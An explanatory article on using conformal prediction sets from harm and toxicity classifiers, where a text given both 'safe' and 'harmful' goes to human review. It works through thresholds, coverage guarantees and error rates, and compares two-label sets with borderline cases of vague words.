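# Conformal prediction sets containing both "safe" and "harmful" as borderline cases

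## Classifiers, prediction sets and vague words

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns the output of a classifier (a program that sorts items into classes) into a set of possible labels. The set contains the true label at a rate the user chooses in advance. When the classifier sorts texts into "safe" and "harmful", some texts receive both labels, and a platform can send those to a person instead of letting the software decide. The practice also relates to vagueness, an old subject in philosophy. "Harmful" is a vague word because, for some texts, even careful readers who know the language are unsure whether it applies.

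### What a harm classifier does

A harm classifier takes in a text and returns a score p between 0 and 1, which serves as an estimate of the probability that the text is harmful. Toxicity classifiers score online comments, and harmful-request classifiers, also called guardrails, score requests to AI systems. Developers usually train a classifier to reproduce labels that people have given to a set of texts.

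Perspective, a free toxicity classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit, is a well-known example. According to Discourse, a maker of forum software, its makers asked people to rate internet comments on a scale from very toxic to very healthy and trained the model on the ratings. The service's home page, *Using machine learning to reduce toxicity online*, defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and is likely to make someone leave the conversation. It defines the score as the likelihood that someone will perceive the text as toxic, so the score concerns readers' reactions as much as the text. Jigsaw is closing the service on 31 December 2026 because, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, AI capabilities have evolved and demand for a standalone tool has fallen.

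OpenAI runs a similar service that remains open. Its documentation, *Moderation*, lists thirteen categories of harm, each with its own score and yes-or-no flag. The "illicit" category covers advice on how to commit illicit acts, such as "how to shoplift". The model scored one frame of a war film 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence, and flagged only the violence category.

A cut-off turns the score into a decision. With a cut-off of 0.5, a comment at 0.49 stays up and a comment at 0.51 comes down. The score doesn't determine where the cut-off should be, and a higher one wrongly removes fewer harmless comments but misses more toxic ones. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) gives an example using comments from Wikipedia's talk pages. They set the cut-off so that the system would wrongly flag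 at most 10 percent of non-toxic comments. At that setting, it caught 70 percent of the toxic ones.

Two systems can also flag similar amounts of text but pick out different texts. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) compares automatic labellers with human labels on Civil Comments, a collection of comments on online news articles. Four of its settings used a cut-off at which the labeller flagged the same share of all comments as humans did. On a sample of 47,201 replies, those settings flagged 7.0 to 9.5 percent, but they caught only 29 to 38 percent of the replies that humans labelled toxic.

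Most safety classifiers must output a single label. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) instructs its guardrail to compare the strongest safe and strongest unsafe readings of a prompt, then output exactly one label. The guardrail therefore answers "safe" or "unsafe" even when the comparison is close.

### The option not to decide

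One alternative is the reject option, which lets the classifier decline to assign any class. The idea comes from work on machines that read printed characters. VisionBib's *General Character Recognition Issues*, a bibliography of the field, credits C. K. Chow's 1957 paper on character recognition with first introducing rejection into classification. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) described an optimum rule for rejecting and showed how the error rate and the rejection rate depend on each other.

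Chow's rule rejects an item, meaning the system declines to classify it, if the probability of its most likely class falls below a threshold. The threshold depends on how bad an error is compared with a rejection. With two classes and a threshold of 0.8, the system classifies a text if its probability of being harmful is at most 0.2 or at least 0.8, and rejects everything in between.

A rejected item still needs an answer. According to the lecture slides *Classification Reliability and Reject Option*, rejection can prompt further investigation by another system or a human supervisor. In moderation, this is usually called escalation, which means sending a text to a human or a stronger model instead of deciding automatically.

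According to the same slides, a weakness of Chow's rule is that it requires good estimates of the probability of each class, which many classifiers do not supply. A classifier may give scores near 0.95 to texts of which only 70 percent are harmful. If it abstains only on scores from 0.2 to 0.8, it will make many decisions that are much less reliable than their scores suggest, and the system's owner gets no warning.

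### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a guarantee that does not depend on the quality of the score. It began with *Learning by Transduction* (Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik, 1998), which starts from a problem with two classes. Given labelled examples and a new unlabelled one, its method predicts the new example's label and measures the evidence for that prediction. It adds the new example to the data once with each label and checks each time how unusual the example looks among the others. If one label makes the example look very unusual, that is evidence for the other label.

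They tested the method on telling 2s from 7s in handwritten digits from US postal data, using 800 examples for training and 100 for testing. The new method made five mistakes and left one digit undecided. A standard support vector machine, the type of classifier they had built on, made one mistake. Unlike the standard machine, the new method also produced a measure of confidence, typically between 90 and 95 percent, which the three then combined with the standard machine's predictions.

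Their method still output a single label. It could do so with high confidence even when both labels looked unusual for an example, which they admitted looks counterintuitive. The statistician A. P. Dawid suggested reporting the figures for both labels. Conformal prediction now returns a set, which can contain both labels.

Angelopoulos and Bates write that Vovk had studied random sequences under the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov in Moscow, and that the notion of how unusual an example looks comes from that work. They also report that in 2002 Vovk, Harris Papadopoulos and Kostas Proedrou developed the "split" version, which trains the classifier only once and is now the most common. Glenn Shafer coined the term "conformal predictor" in December 2003, while he and Vovk were writing a book on the method. Tran, Tran and colleagues (2026) report in *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution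 Regression* that its uses now include medical imaging, image segmentation and large language models.

The split version needs a calibration set of labelled texts kept out of training, which the method uses to compute the thresholds for including each label. Angelopoulos and Bates give 500 examples as a moderate size. For each new text, the method returns a prediction set containing every label that passes its threshold. The set can contain only "safe", only "harmful" or both, or it can be empty. If it contains one label, the system acts on that label without review.

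A set containing both "safe" and "harmful" means that the calibration data give too little reason to exclude either label. It does not mean that the text is both safe and harmful, because the method assumes that each text has exactly one true label.

The error level, written α, determines how much reason is enough. It is the share of texts whose true label the prediction sets may miss, and the user chooses it in advance. With an error level of 0.1, about 900 of every 1,000 prediction sets should contain the true label. The share of sets that contain the true label is called the coverage.

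Coverage is an average over many texts. A system that gave every text both labels would always include the true one but would not distinguish safe texts from harmful ones, so the classifier's quality still matters. Angelopoulos and Bates stress that the guarantee holds even if the scores are random noise, but the sets are then useless. A good classifier produces many one-label sets at the same error level.

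The guarantee also requires the calibration texts and new texts to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Random samples from a single stream of comments meet this condition. It may fail if the new comments come from another forum or were written after a new insult became popular.

### Vague words and their borderline cases

Some texts are hard to label because the classifier is poor, and others because the label itself is a vague word. Philosophers widely agree that a word is vague to the extent that it has borderline cases, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*. A borderline case is one to which the word neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. The encyclopedia's example for "tall" is a man of 1.8 metres. His height is known, so measuring him more precisely would not settle whether he is tall.

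Missing information can also make a case look borderline. A man standing far off at dusk may be hard to classify as tall or not tall until somebody measures him. The encyclopedia calls this a relative borderline case, because the doubt is relative to one way of finding out. It calls a borderline case absolute only if no possible inquiry could settle it. Philosophers disagree about what makes a case absolutely borderline, and some doubt that any case must count as borderline.

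A word's penumbra is the range of its borderline cases. Bertrand Russell (1923) used the term in *Vagueness*, in a general account of language in which a word certainly applies over some area, is questionable within a penumbra, and certainly does not apply beyond that. He also noted that the penumbra itself has no exact limit, just as nobody can give the height at which men stop being clearly short and start being borderline.

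"Harmful" is vague in the same way. Suppose people ask an AI system for plans to get by on less sleep. A plan for seven hours a night is harmless, while a plan for one hour a night over a month is harmful. If the requests go from seven hours down to one in one-minute steps, no single step seems to turn a safe request into a harmful one, and competent speakers would hesitate to call some of the requests in between either safe or harmful. Other requests are doubtful only because a fact is missing. Instructions for opening a lock without its key may be harmless if the owner of the door asks for them and harmful if a burglar does, and a classifier that receives only one sentence cannot determine who is asking.

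Written definitions do not remove the vagueness. The guardrail instruction in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* defines an unsafe prompt as one that requests or encourages "harmful, illegal, abusive, or dangerous actions", and at least three of those four adjectives have obvious borderline cases. Perspective API's definition of toxicity relies on the similarly vague words "rude" and "unreasonable". This vagueness leads annotators to give the same text different labels. Carelessness and differences in background also produce disagreement, so it is at best an indirect sign of a borderline case.

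### The proposal

Villate-Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz (2024) applied conformal prediction to comment moderation in *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection*. They contrast automatic moderation, in which software works alone, with collaborative moderation, in which software and human moderators make up for each other's weaknesses. In their framework, a comment goes to a human moderator if its prediction set contains both labels. If the set contains one label, the system relies on its classifier. They found no earlier work that had applied conformal prediction specifically to toxic language, apart from introductory examples by Angelopoulos and Bates.

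The full system from Villate-Castillo and colleagues also predicts how much annotators would disagree about a comment, and it escalates the comment when the predicted disagreement exceeds a limit that moderators can adjust. It thus measures the classifier's uncertainty about the label separately from the ambiguity of the comment, and either can trigger human review.

A bolder proposal is to treat every text with a two-label set as a borderline case of "harmful" and to escalate it for that reason. Russell describes a vague word as having an area where it applies, an area where it does not, and a doubtful zone between them, called the penumbra. Conformal prediction sorts texts in a similar way, into "harmful" alone, "safe" alone, and both, apart from the rare empty set. If the two divisions matched, a platform could use two-label sets as a measurable proxy for the penumbra and would have a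 principled reason for choosing which texts to send to human reviewers.

A set containing both "safe" and "harmful" is far from certain to mark a borderline case, because it looks the same whether the classifier lacked information or the word itself leaves the case open. If the classifier lacked information, the reviewer should look for the missing fact. If the word leaves the case open, there may be nothing further to find, and the reviewer has to decide where to draw a line that ordinary usage doesn't settle.

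How far the proposal can go depends on whether the sets keep their meaning when the texts change, and whether they match a penumbra even when nothing changes. Moderation faces constant distribution shift, a change after calibration in the incoming texts or in how they should be labelled, because users invent slang and platforms rewrite their rules. Thresholds based on last year's comments may then give one label to texts that should go to a reviewer, or send reviewers many texts that are plainly safe. Even without such a shift, lowering the error level yields more two-label sets from the same classifier and the same texts, although the meaning of "harmful" hasn't changed.

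## How a prediction set comes to contain both labels

Conformal prediction starts from nonconformity, a number that measures how badly a label fits a text. For a classifier that outputs probabilities, a common choice is one minus the label's probability. If the classifier gives "harmful" a probability p of 0.8, the text's nonconformity is 0.2 for "harmful" and 0.8 for "safe". Villate-Castillo and colleagues say that nonconformity measures are typically based on the classifier's own output.

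### One threshold for both labels

In the split version, as Angelopoulos and Bates present it, the developer takes n labelled calibration texts and computes the nonconformity of each text's true label. A harmful text with a score of 0.9 has a nonconformity of 0.1, while a safe text with the same score has a nonconformity of 0.9 because the classifier was badly wrong about it. The developer then sorts the n values from smallest to largest and sets the threshold, q, to the value in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.

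The prediction set for a new text includes every label whose nonconformity is at most q. In terms of the score, it includes "harmful" if p ≥ 1 − q and "safe" if p ≤ q. If q is 0.7, every text that scores from 0.3 to 0.7 gets both labels.

The formula uses n + 1 because the new text is ranked together with the n calibration texts. If the texts are exchangeable, the nonconformity of the new text's true label is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places. With 19 calibration texts and an error level of 0.10, the position is 20 × 0.9 = 18. Ties aside, the new text's value falls at or below the 18th calibration value in 18 cases out of 20, which gives the 90 percent coverage the user asked for.

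A single threshold works badly when one label is rare. If 5 percent of comments are harmful, a system that labels every comment "safe" has 95 percent coverage and misses every harmful comment. Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman (2016), in *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels*, worked through a case with two overlapping classes, one of which made up 95 percent of the items. Coverage was almost complete for the common class but could be quite low for the rare one.

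### A threshold for each label

To fix this, the developer divides the calibration set by true label and computes one threshold from the harmful texts and another from the safe ones. Nobody knows the true label of a new text, so the method tries both labels and compares the nonconformity of each with that label's threshold. This gives label-conditional coverage, which holds separately among truly harmful and truly safe texts.

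Suppose a platform has 19 harmful and 19 safe calibration texts and chooses an error level of 0.10. The threshold for each label is the 18th smallest of its 19 values, say 0.70 for "harmful" and 0.55 for "safe". At an error level of 0.30, each threshold would be the 14th smallest value (20 × 0.7 = 14), which might be 0.40 for "harmful" and 0.30 for "safe".

| Error level | Threshold for "harmful" | Threshold for "safe" | Set includes "harmful" if | Set includes "safe" if | Scores in the middle |
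|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.55 | p ≥ 0.30 | p ≤ 0.55 | 0.30 to 0.55: both labels |
| 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | p ≥ 0.60 | p ≤ 0.30 | between 0.30 and 0.60: no label |

At the lower error level, 18 of the 19 harmful texts score at least 0.30, and 18 of the 19 safe texts score at most 0.55. A text gets both labels if its score is in the overlap, from 0.30 to 0.55, so a text that scores 0.45 goes to a reviewer. At the higher error level, the same text gets an empty set, although the classifier and the calibration labels are unchanged.

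Having too few calibration texts can also produce two-label sets. With 19 harmful texts, the threshold for any error level below 0.05 would be the 20th smallest of 19 values, which does not exist. The method therefore puts "harmful" in every set, and every text that qualifies as "safe" gets both labels. Excluding a label at an error level of 0.01 requires at least 99 calibration texts with that label.

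With enough calibration texts and accurate probabilities, the method rarely adds a second label that isn't needed for coverage. Sadinle and colleagues proved that if a classifier's probabilities are exactly right, using a separate threshold for each label's probability produces the fewest labels per text, on average, of any method with the same label-conditional coverage.

### Why two-label and empty sets exclude each other

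No error level can produce both two-label sets and empty sets, because the two nonconformity values of a text, 1 − p for "harmful" and p for "safe", add up to 1. A text gets both labels only if neither value exceeds its threshold, which requires the two thresholds to add up to at least 1. It gets no label only if both values exceed their thresholds, which requires the thresholds to add up to less than 1. In the example, the thresholds add up to 1.25 at an error level of 0.10, which produces two-label sets, and to 0.70 at 0.30, which produces empty sets. Sadinle and colleagues give an equivalent proof.

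The restriction applies only when there are two labels. Sadinle and colleagues also simulated three overlapping classes. At an error level of 0.2, some points had no label and none had several. At 0.1, some had no label and others had several. At 0.05, every point had at least one label, and more points had several than at 0.1.

Sets containing both labels appear when the classifier separates safe from harmful texts too poorly for the chosen error level, α. This happens if, at the cut-off where it wrongly flags a share α of the safe texts, it misses more than a share α of the harmful ones. If it misses a smaller share, some sets are empty instead. Sadinle and colleagues therefore treat empty sets as a sign that the user could choose a lower error level.

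As the error level rises from a low value, the two-label band narrows from both sides until its edges meet. If the error level rises further, the edges cross and a band of empty sets opens around the point where they met. The last texts to keep both labels are therefore the first to get empty sets. In *Cautious Deep Learning*, Hechtlinger, Póczos and Wasserman (2018) object to probability-based sets because inputs for which all classes are equally probable are the most likely to get an empty set, even though their sets ought to list every class.

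Developers can also rule out empty sets. Sadinle and colleagues consider filling them with the label an ordinary classifier would choose. With a cut-off of 0.5, the text at 0.45 would then be labelled "safe", the third different result for that text from the same classifier. Filling never reduces coverage, because it only adds labels, and with two labels no other method without empty sets gives fewer labels on average. However, it gives some ambiguous cases a single label, which hides their ambiguity. Angelopoulos and Bates describe another measure, adaptive prediction sets, which adds labels from the most to the least probable until their total probability reaches a threshold. With two labels, the set contains only the more probable label if that label's probability reaches the threshold, and both labels otherwise.

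### Ambiguity and novelty

In *Classification with Reject Option*, Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025) treat both two-label and empty sets as refusals to decide. They interpret a two-label set as a sign of ambiguity, because the predictor is too confident in both labels to choose between them, and an empty set as a sign of novelty, because the predictor is not confident enough in either label.

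They take these two categories from *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021). A model rejects an example for ambiguity if it cannot determine how inputs relate to labels near that example. The classes may overlap there, the input may lack a relevant fact, or the model may be too simple, and more training data may not help. A model rejects an example for novelty if it is too different from anything in the training data. The example may be an outlier, an input designed to cause an error, or the result of a gradual change in the data.

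Sets based on a classifier's probabilities do not distinguish ambiguous texts from novel ones. The text with a score of 0.45 would count as ambiguous at an error level of 0.10 and as novel at 0.30, although its resemblance to the training texts has not changed. A stream of comments can also contain both kinds of text, and a system that cannot produce both kinds of set at one setting cannot report both. The distinction would be useful in moderation because an ambiguous comment needs a moderator's judgement, while a run of novel comments suggests that the classifier needs retraining.

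Novel texts may also get one-label sets. The thresholds apply to p alone, so two texts with the same score always get the same set, even if one resembles thousands of training comments and the other is in a language absent from the training data. A threat in unfamiliar slang might score 0.02, get the single label "safe" and go online without review. Guan and Tibshirani (2019), in *Prediction and outlier detection in classification problems*, illustrate the problem with logistic regression, a standard classifier that outputs probabilities. Their model separated two classes almost perfectly in the training data, but it also assigned most points far from all of that data to one class with high confidence.

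Krstajic (2020), in *A critical assessment of conformal prediction methods applied in binary classification settings*, raises the same objection about drug discovery. Researchers there often use a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, and measure nonconformity by the share of votes. A review had counted 18 published papers that did this. In theory, nonconformity measures how different a new example is from earlier ones. Krstajic asks how a predicted probability that a compound is soluble could measure that difference, and finds no theoretical or empirical support for the practice.

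### Measuring nonconformity by distance

Nonconformity can also be the distance between a new text and the nearest training text with a given label. To measure it, the developer represents each text as a list of numbers, so that similar texts lie close together. The developer then uses the calibration texts to set a threshold for each label, as before.

The two values no longer have to add up to 1. Suppose both thresholds are 2. A text at a distance of 1 from the nearest harmful example and 1.5 from the nearest safe one gets both labels. A text at distances of 1 and 5 gets only "harmful", and one at distances of 6 and 7 gets neither label. All three results occur at the same error level, and the text that gets the empty set is now the one unlike anything in the training data.

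Hechtlinger and colleagues use density, which is closely related to distance. Their method estimates how common inputs like the new one are within each class, and includes a class in the prediction set if the estimate is high enough. They tested it on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. At an error level of 0.01, all 100 images of random noise got empty sets. At an error level of 0.5, all 11 paintings by Jackson Pollock also got empty sets, whereas a standard network assigned 7 of them to classes such as "Ant" or "Spider Web" with a probability above 0.5.

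Some measures built from distances have the same limitation as probabilities. Krstajic quotes one from a tutorial by Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk. It divides the distance to the nearest example with the same label by the distance to the nearest example with a different label. With two labels, the value for "safe" is one divided by the value for "harmful", so two-label and empty sets again cannot occur at the same setting. A text at distances of 10 and 11 also gets the same values as a text at 1 and 1.1, so the values don't show that the first text is far from examples of both labels. The interpretation by Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues requires a measure that scores each label without reference to the other.

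Judging each label on its own also has a drawback, because it discards the comparison between them. Guan and Tibshirani constructed two classes that differed clearly in one of ten features and were alike in the other nine. Density-based sets gave both labels to a large share of the points, although that one feature was enough to separate most of them. Safe and harmful requests can be alike in the same way. "How do I kill a process on my server?" shares most of its words with a request about killing a person, so a measure of overall similarity may place it close to both safe and harmful requests. The two-label set would then be a result of the measure, since the request itself is unambiguous.

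In a nearest-neighbour experiment, Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues used a collection of 1,055 chemicals in two classes. They trained on 100 examples and tested on 200 new ones, repeating the test 100 times. Even at the best error level, only about 40 percent of the sets contained exactly one label. A moderation system with the same results would send at least 60 percent of its comments to reviewers.

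With density-based measures, the error level still affects whether an unusual input gets both labels or none. Hechtlinger and colleagues trained a network to classify celebrity photographs as male or female. It was right 96.3 percent of the time on new photographs from the same collection, but only 57.7 percent of the time on photographs from IMDb and Wikipedia, which had more varied poses and had been prepared differently. When they formed density-based sets for the IMDb and Wikipedia photographs, many got both labels at low error levels, and many got none at high error levels. At a low error level, the method excludes a label only if the input is very unusual for that label, so a moderately unusual input can get both. Density-based sets can therefore show that an input is unfamiliar, but an input that gets both labels may be unfamiliar too.

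Guan and Tibshirani's BCOPS method looks for outliers while still comparing classes. For each label, it trains a classifier to distinguish training examples with that label from a batch of new, unlabelled examples. An input gets an empty set if it is rare in every known class relative to the new batch. BCOPS keeps label-conditional coverage for the known classes, but it must learn from a batch of new texts before it can judge them. *Effects of label noise on the classification of outlier observations* (2025) uses BCOPS and also treats an input with an empty set as a possible outlier.

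### Comparison with a review band set by hand

In the worked example, which uses an error level of 0.10, the system treats texts with classifier scores below 0.30 as safe and those with scores above 0.55 as harmful, and sends everything in between to a person. Operators can also set such a band by hand. AWS's *Use Human Loop Activation Conditions JSON Schema with Amazon Rekognition* gives an image moderation example in which a person reviews an image if the software's confidence is between 90 and 99 for one nudity label or between 80 and 99 for another. Coral Project's *Toxic Comments* describes a threshold for comments, set at 0.8 by default. A commenter whose text scores higher gets a warning and a chance to rewrite it. If the new version is still above the threshold, it goes to moderators.

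An operator who set the thresholds to 0.30 and 0.55 by hand would get the same decisions as the conformal method. But the conformal method calculates each threshold from labelled texts with one label, so recalibrating adjusts the thresholds when the classifier changes. If an update replaced every score with its square, the scores would fall but the texts would stay in the same order. A fixed band from 0.30 to 0.55 would then catch texts that used to score between about 0.55 and 0.74, and nobody would review the texts that used to be in it. If the developer recalibrated with the same 38 texts, the band would move to between 0.09 and about 0.30 and contain the same texts as before. This is because each threshold depends only on how texts with the same label rank against one another, which the update did not change.

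Chow's rule sets a band based on the costs of errors and rejections, and this band is always centred on 0.5. A conformal band with separate thresholds can lie anywhere, for example between 0.05 and 0.35 for a classifier that rarely gives high scores. Sadinle and colleagues argue that the cost of a rejection has no direct practical meaning and can be hard to choose. An error level is easier to interpret, but it doesn't account for the cost of a mistake or the number of moderators available. An operator who sets a band by hand can adjust its width until the moderators can keep up. With the conformal method, the error level and the classifier determine the workload, so changing the workload means changing the coverage or finding a better classifier.

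Reviewing only results within a band of scores misses confident mistakes, such as the threat in unfamiliar slang that scores 0.02. AWS also lets operators send reviewers a random share of all results, such as 5 percent. These random checks can uncover confident mistakes because they do not depend on the score.

### Calibrating on non-toxic comments only

The toxic-comment example by Angelopoulos and Bates uses conformal calibration but never produces a two-label set. They treat toxic comments as outliers and calibrate only on non-toxic ones. The toxicity score is the nonconformity score, and the system flags a new comment if its score is above the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest of the n calibration scores.

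This is the "safe" half of the method with two thresholds. With the 19 safe texts from the worked example and an error level of 0.10, the system would flag every comment with a score above 0.55. The error level limits how many non-toxic comments the system flags, but nothing limits how many toxic comments it misses, because the calibration uses no toxic comments. The system also never tests whether "toxic" fits a comment, so it can only flag a comment or not, and one with a score of 0.45 would go online without review.

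When the system used Detoxify, a ready-made toxicity classifier, it missed a French comment that compared the effect of someone's speech to that of a rabbit's fart on an oilcloth. It also wrongly flagged an Italian comment that said it was ridiculous to call Wikipedia a free encyclopedia.

A second threshold, calibrated on toxic comments, would turn the flag into a method that can return both labels. At an error level of 0.10, this threshold would have to include the label "toxic" for about 90 percent of toxic comments. The flag caught only 70 percent, so the new threshold would be lower than the flag's cut-off. About 20 percent of toxic comments would score between the two and get both labels, and the remaining 10 percent would be labelled only "non-toxic". Reviewers would then see about two-thirds of the toxic comments that the flag missed, along with every non-toxic comment in the same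 score range.

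## What the coverage guarantee says about automatic and escalated decisions

Suppose a platform calibrates its thresholds on 500 comments at an error level of 0.10. The next comment's prediction set then contains the true label with a probability of at least 90 percent and at most 90.2 percent. For n calibration texts, Angelopoulos and Bates state the guarantee as

1 − α ≤ P(the set contains the true label) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

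The lower bound requires only that the texts be exchangeable. The upper bound also requires that no two nonconformity values be equal, which a developer can ensure by adding tiny random noise to each value.

The coverage guarantee follows from the ranking argument behind the threshold. If the threshold is the k-th smallest of n calibration values, the nonconformity of the new text's true label is at or below it with probability k/(n + 1). With 500 calibration texts, k is 451, so the probability is 451/501, or just over 90 percent.

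This probability is an average over both the calibration texts and the new text. If a platform calibrates only once, its long-run coverage may be higher or lower than 90 percent. If the texts are independent draws from one stream, that coverage follows a beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k. According to Angelopoulos and Bates, 1,000 calibration texts typically give coverage between 88 and 92 percent. With 19 texts, about one calibration set in twelve gives coverage below 80 percent.

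### Coverage on average, for each label and for a single text

Because the guarantee is an average over all texts, errors can be concentrated in one group. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population with 90 percent of people in group A and 10 percent in group B. If the sets are always right for group A and always wrong for group B, coverage is still 90 percent. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives a medical example in which a doctor's predictions could be right for 95 percent of patients overall but wrong for every patient under 25. On a platform, the neglected group might be people who write in a minority dialect.

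Using a separate threshold for each label gives label-conditional coverage, which prevents the errors from being concentrated in one label. The limit on errors for harmful texts matters more for safety. If empty sets also go to reviewers, a harmful text can go online unreviewed only if its set contains "safe" alone. At an error level of 0.10, this happens to at most 10 percent of harmful texts.

A developer can also guarantee coverage within any group that the system can identify without knowing the label, such as comments in one language. To do this, the developer calibrates separately for each group, which requires enough calibration texts from each.

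Someone whose comment is under review would want a stronger guarantee, that the set for that particular comment has a 90 percent chance of containing the correct label. Barber and colleagues make the same point about patients, who are not helped by accurate predictions for other people when their own are inaccurate.

### Why no method can guarantee coverage for every text

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) proves that no method, conformal or not, can guarantee coverage for every single text without assumptions about the data, unless its sets are useless.

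For any text x, such as a pancake recipe, we can imagine a second stream of texts that is identical to the real one, except that a tiny share ε of it consists of copies of x with the true label "harmful". Because x almost never occurs apart from these copies, a method that guarantees 90 percent coverage for every text must include "harmful" in the set for x at least 90 percent of the time in the second stream.

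The method uses only n calibration texts. The chance that they include one of the added copies is at most nε, and without such a copy the two streams are indistinguishable. In the real stream, the method must therefore include "harmful" in the recipe's prediction set with probability at least 90 percent minus nε. Since ε can be as small as we like, that probability must be at least 90 percent.

The same argument applies to "safe". Each label is missing from the set at most 10 percent of the time, so the set contains both at least 80 percent of the time for every text, however obvious its label. A method that ignored the text and returned both labels 90 percent of the time and an empty set otherwise would meet the same guarantee.

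The theorem assumes that no single text has a positive probability of appearing. If the same texts keep recurring, a developer can calculate a threshold for each, as a platform could for a slogan that users paste thousands of times. But most comments appear only once, and the argument holds almost unchanged for a text much rarer than one in n.

Barber and colleagues also examined the weaker aim of coverage within every subgroup that makes up at least a share δ of the population. One simple method is to lower the error level from α to αδ, so that a subgroup's coverage would be high enough even if it contained all the errors. With this method, 95 percent coverage in every subgroup of at least 10 percent requires 99.5 percent coverage overall. They proved that no method can do substantially better for numerical predictions. With an imperfect harm classifier, 99.5 percent coverage could require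 giving both labels to most texts.

A more limited guarantee is possible, such as one that holds only for groups of similar cases. How hard this is to achieve depends on how complex the collection of groups is. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) notes that many researchers are still looking for guarantees stronger than average coverage.

### How often automatic decisions are wrong

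A two-label set always contains the true label, and an empty set never does. All other errors therefore fall on one-label sets, where the system acts without review. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues use this fact to calculate how often one-label sets are wrong. The sets that miss the true label are the empty ones and the wrong one-label ones, and together they make up a share α of all sets:

α = share of empty sets + (one-label error rate × share of one-label sets)

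Rearranging gives

one-label error rate = (α − share of empty sets) / share of one-label sets

Suppose the error level is 0.10, 40 percent of texts get both labels, and none get an empty set. The remaining 60 percent get one label, and their error rate is 0.10/0.60, or 16.7 percent. Out of 10,000 texts, the system decides 6,000 automatically and gets 1,000 of them wrong. An operator who took 90 percent coverage to mean that 90 percent of automatic decisions are right would expect only 600 errors.

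A classifier that outputs random numbers between 0 and 1 does even worse. At an error level of 0.10, the 80 percent of texts with scores from about 0.1 to 0.9 get both labels. The other 20 percent get one label, which is wrong half the time (0.10/0.20), so coverage is still 90 percent.

Empty sets lower the one-label error rate because they account for part of the error level α. If α is 0.30, with 20 percent of the sets empty and the rest containing one label, the one-label error rate is 0.10/0.80, or 12.5 percent. This benefit depends on sending texts with empty sets to reviewers. If the system fills those sets with the more probable label, it automatically decides the texts that are hardest for it to classify.

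The one-label error rate also combines two kinds of mistake, publishing harmful texts and removing safe ones. The table gives an invented example with 10,000 texts, 5 percent of them harmful, and coverage of exactly 90 percent for each label.

| True label | Set contains only "safe" | Set contains both labels | Set contains only "harmful" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe (9,500 texts) | 6,650 | 1,900 | 950 |
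| Harmful (500 texts) | 50 | 150 | 300 |

The system makes 7,950 automatic decisions and gets 1,000 of them wrong, or 12.6 percent. But of the 6,700 texts it labels "safe", only 50 are harmful, or 0.7 percent. Of the 1,250 texts it labels "harmful", 950 are safe, or 76 percent. A platform that deleted every text with the single label "harmful" would mostly delete safe texts, even though its sets meet the label-conditional guarantee.

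An operator can estimate the overall one-label error rate without labelling any new texts. If n new texts produce e empty sets and s one-label sets, the estimate is (nα − e)/s. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues tried it on three datasets, including one for spam detection. On the spam dataset, they found that very low error rates were possible, but perhaps only by rejecting too many cases. The estimate was noisy at high error levels, where few sets contained exactly one label.

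The same calculation works for any group the operator can recognise, such as comments in one language. The operator does not know which new texts are truly harmful, so for that group they have to estimate the shares of empty and one-label sets from labelled texts.

The formula is exact only if the method learns the true label of each text before judging the next one and breaks ties at random. For a platform that calibrates once, Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues recommend running the method at a lower error level:

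α′ = α − √(ln(1/δ) / 2h)

Here h is the number of calibration texts, and δ is the risk the operator accepts of drawing a calibration set that gives too little coverage. With 1,000 calibration texts and both the error level and δ set to 0.10, the lower level is 0.066. There is then at least a 90 percent chance of drawing a calibration set for which no more than 10 percent of future prediction sets miss the true label.

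In that case, the one-label error rate is at most (0.10 − share of empty sets) / share of one-label sets, using the shares found at the lower level. If half the sets contain both labels and none are empty, the limit is 20 percent. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues use the lower level of 0.066 instead of 0.10 in this formula, but their derivation supports only 0.10.

The correction is stricter than necessary, and in this example it would produce a negative error level with 115 or fewer calibration texts. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates instead calculate the lower level from the beta distribution. With 1,000 calibration texts, this gives a level of about 0.088, so fewer texts get both labels than with the correction.

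### Coverage does not limit the number of escalated texts

The coverage guarantee puts almost no limit on the share of two-label sets. These sets always contain the true label, so their share cannot exceed the coverage, which the upper bound keeps close to 1 − α. At an error level of 0.05, up to about 95 percent of texts could need review, so the guarantee is of little use to a platform deciding how many moderators to hire.

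The system in *ToxLens* (Strømme, de Sá and Ascher, 2026) predicts the toxicity of molecules, not texts, but it uses the same rule with two labels and one threshold. At an error level of 0.05, the share of molecules that got both labels ranged from 0 to 79.6 percent across 11 endpoints, which are separate tests of biological effects. The table shows six of the endpoints.

| Endpoint | Positive cases in the calibration data | Threshold | Molecules with both labels |
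|---|---|---|---|
| Acute oral toxicity | 300 of 694 | 0.80 | 79.6% |
| Antioxidant response | 92 of 531 | 0.91 | 65.4% |
| Bacterial mutations | 437 of 784 | 0.81 | 57.6% |
| Disruption of mitochondria | 72 of 492 | 0.84 | 29.0% |
| p53 stress response | 51 of 614 | 0.75 | 16.5% |
| Activity at the binding site of the oestrogen receptor | 22 of 623 | 0.29 | 0.0% |

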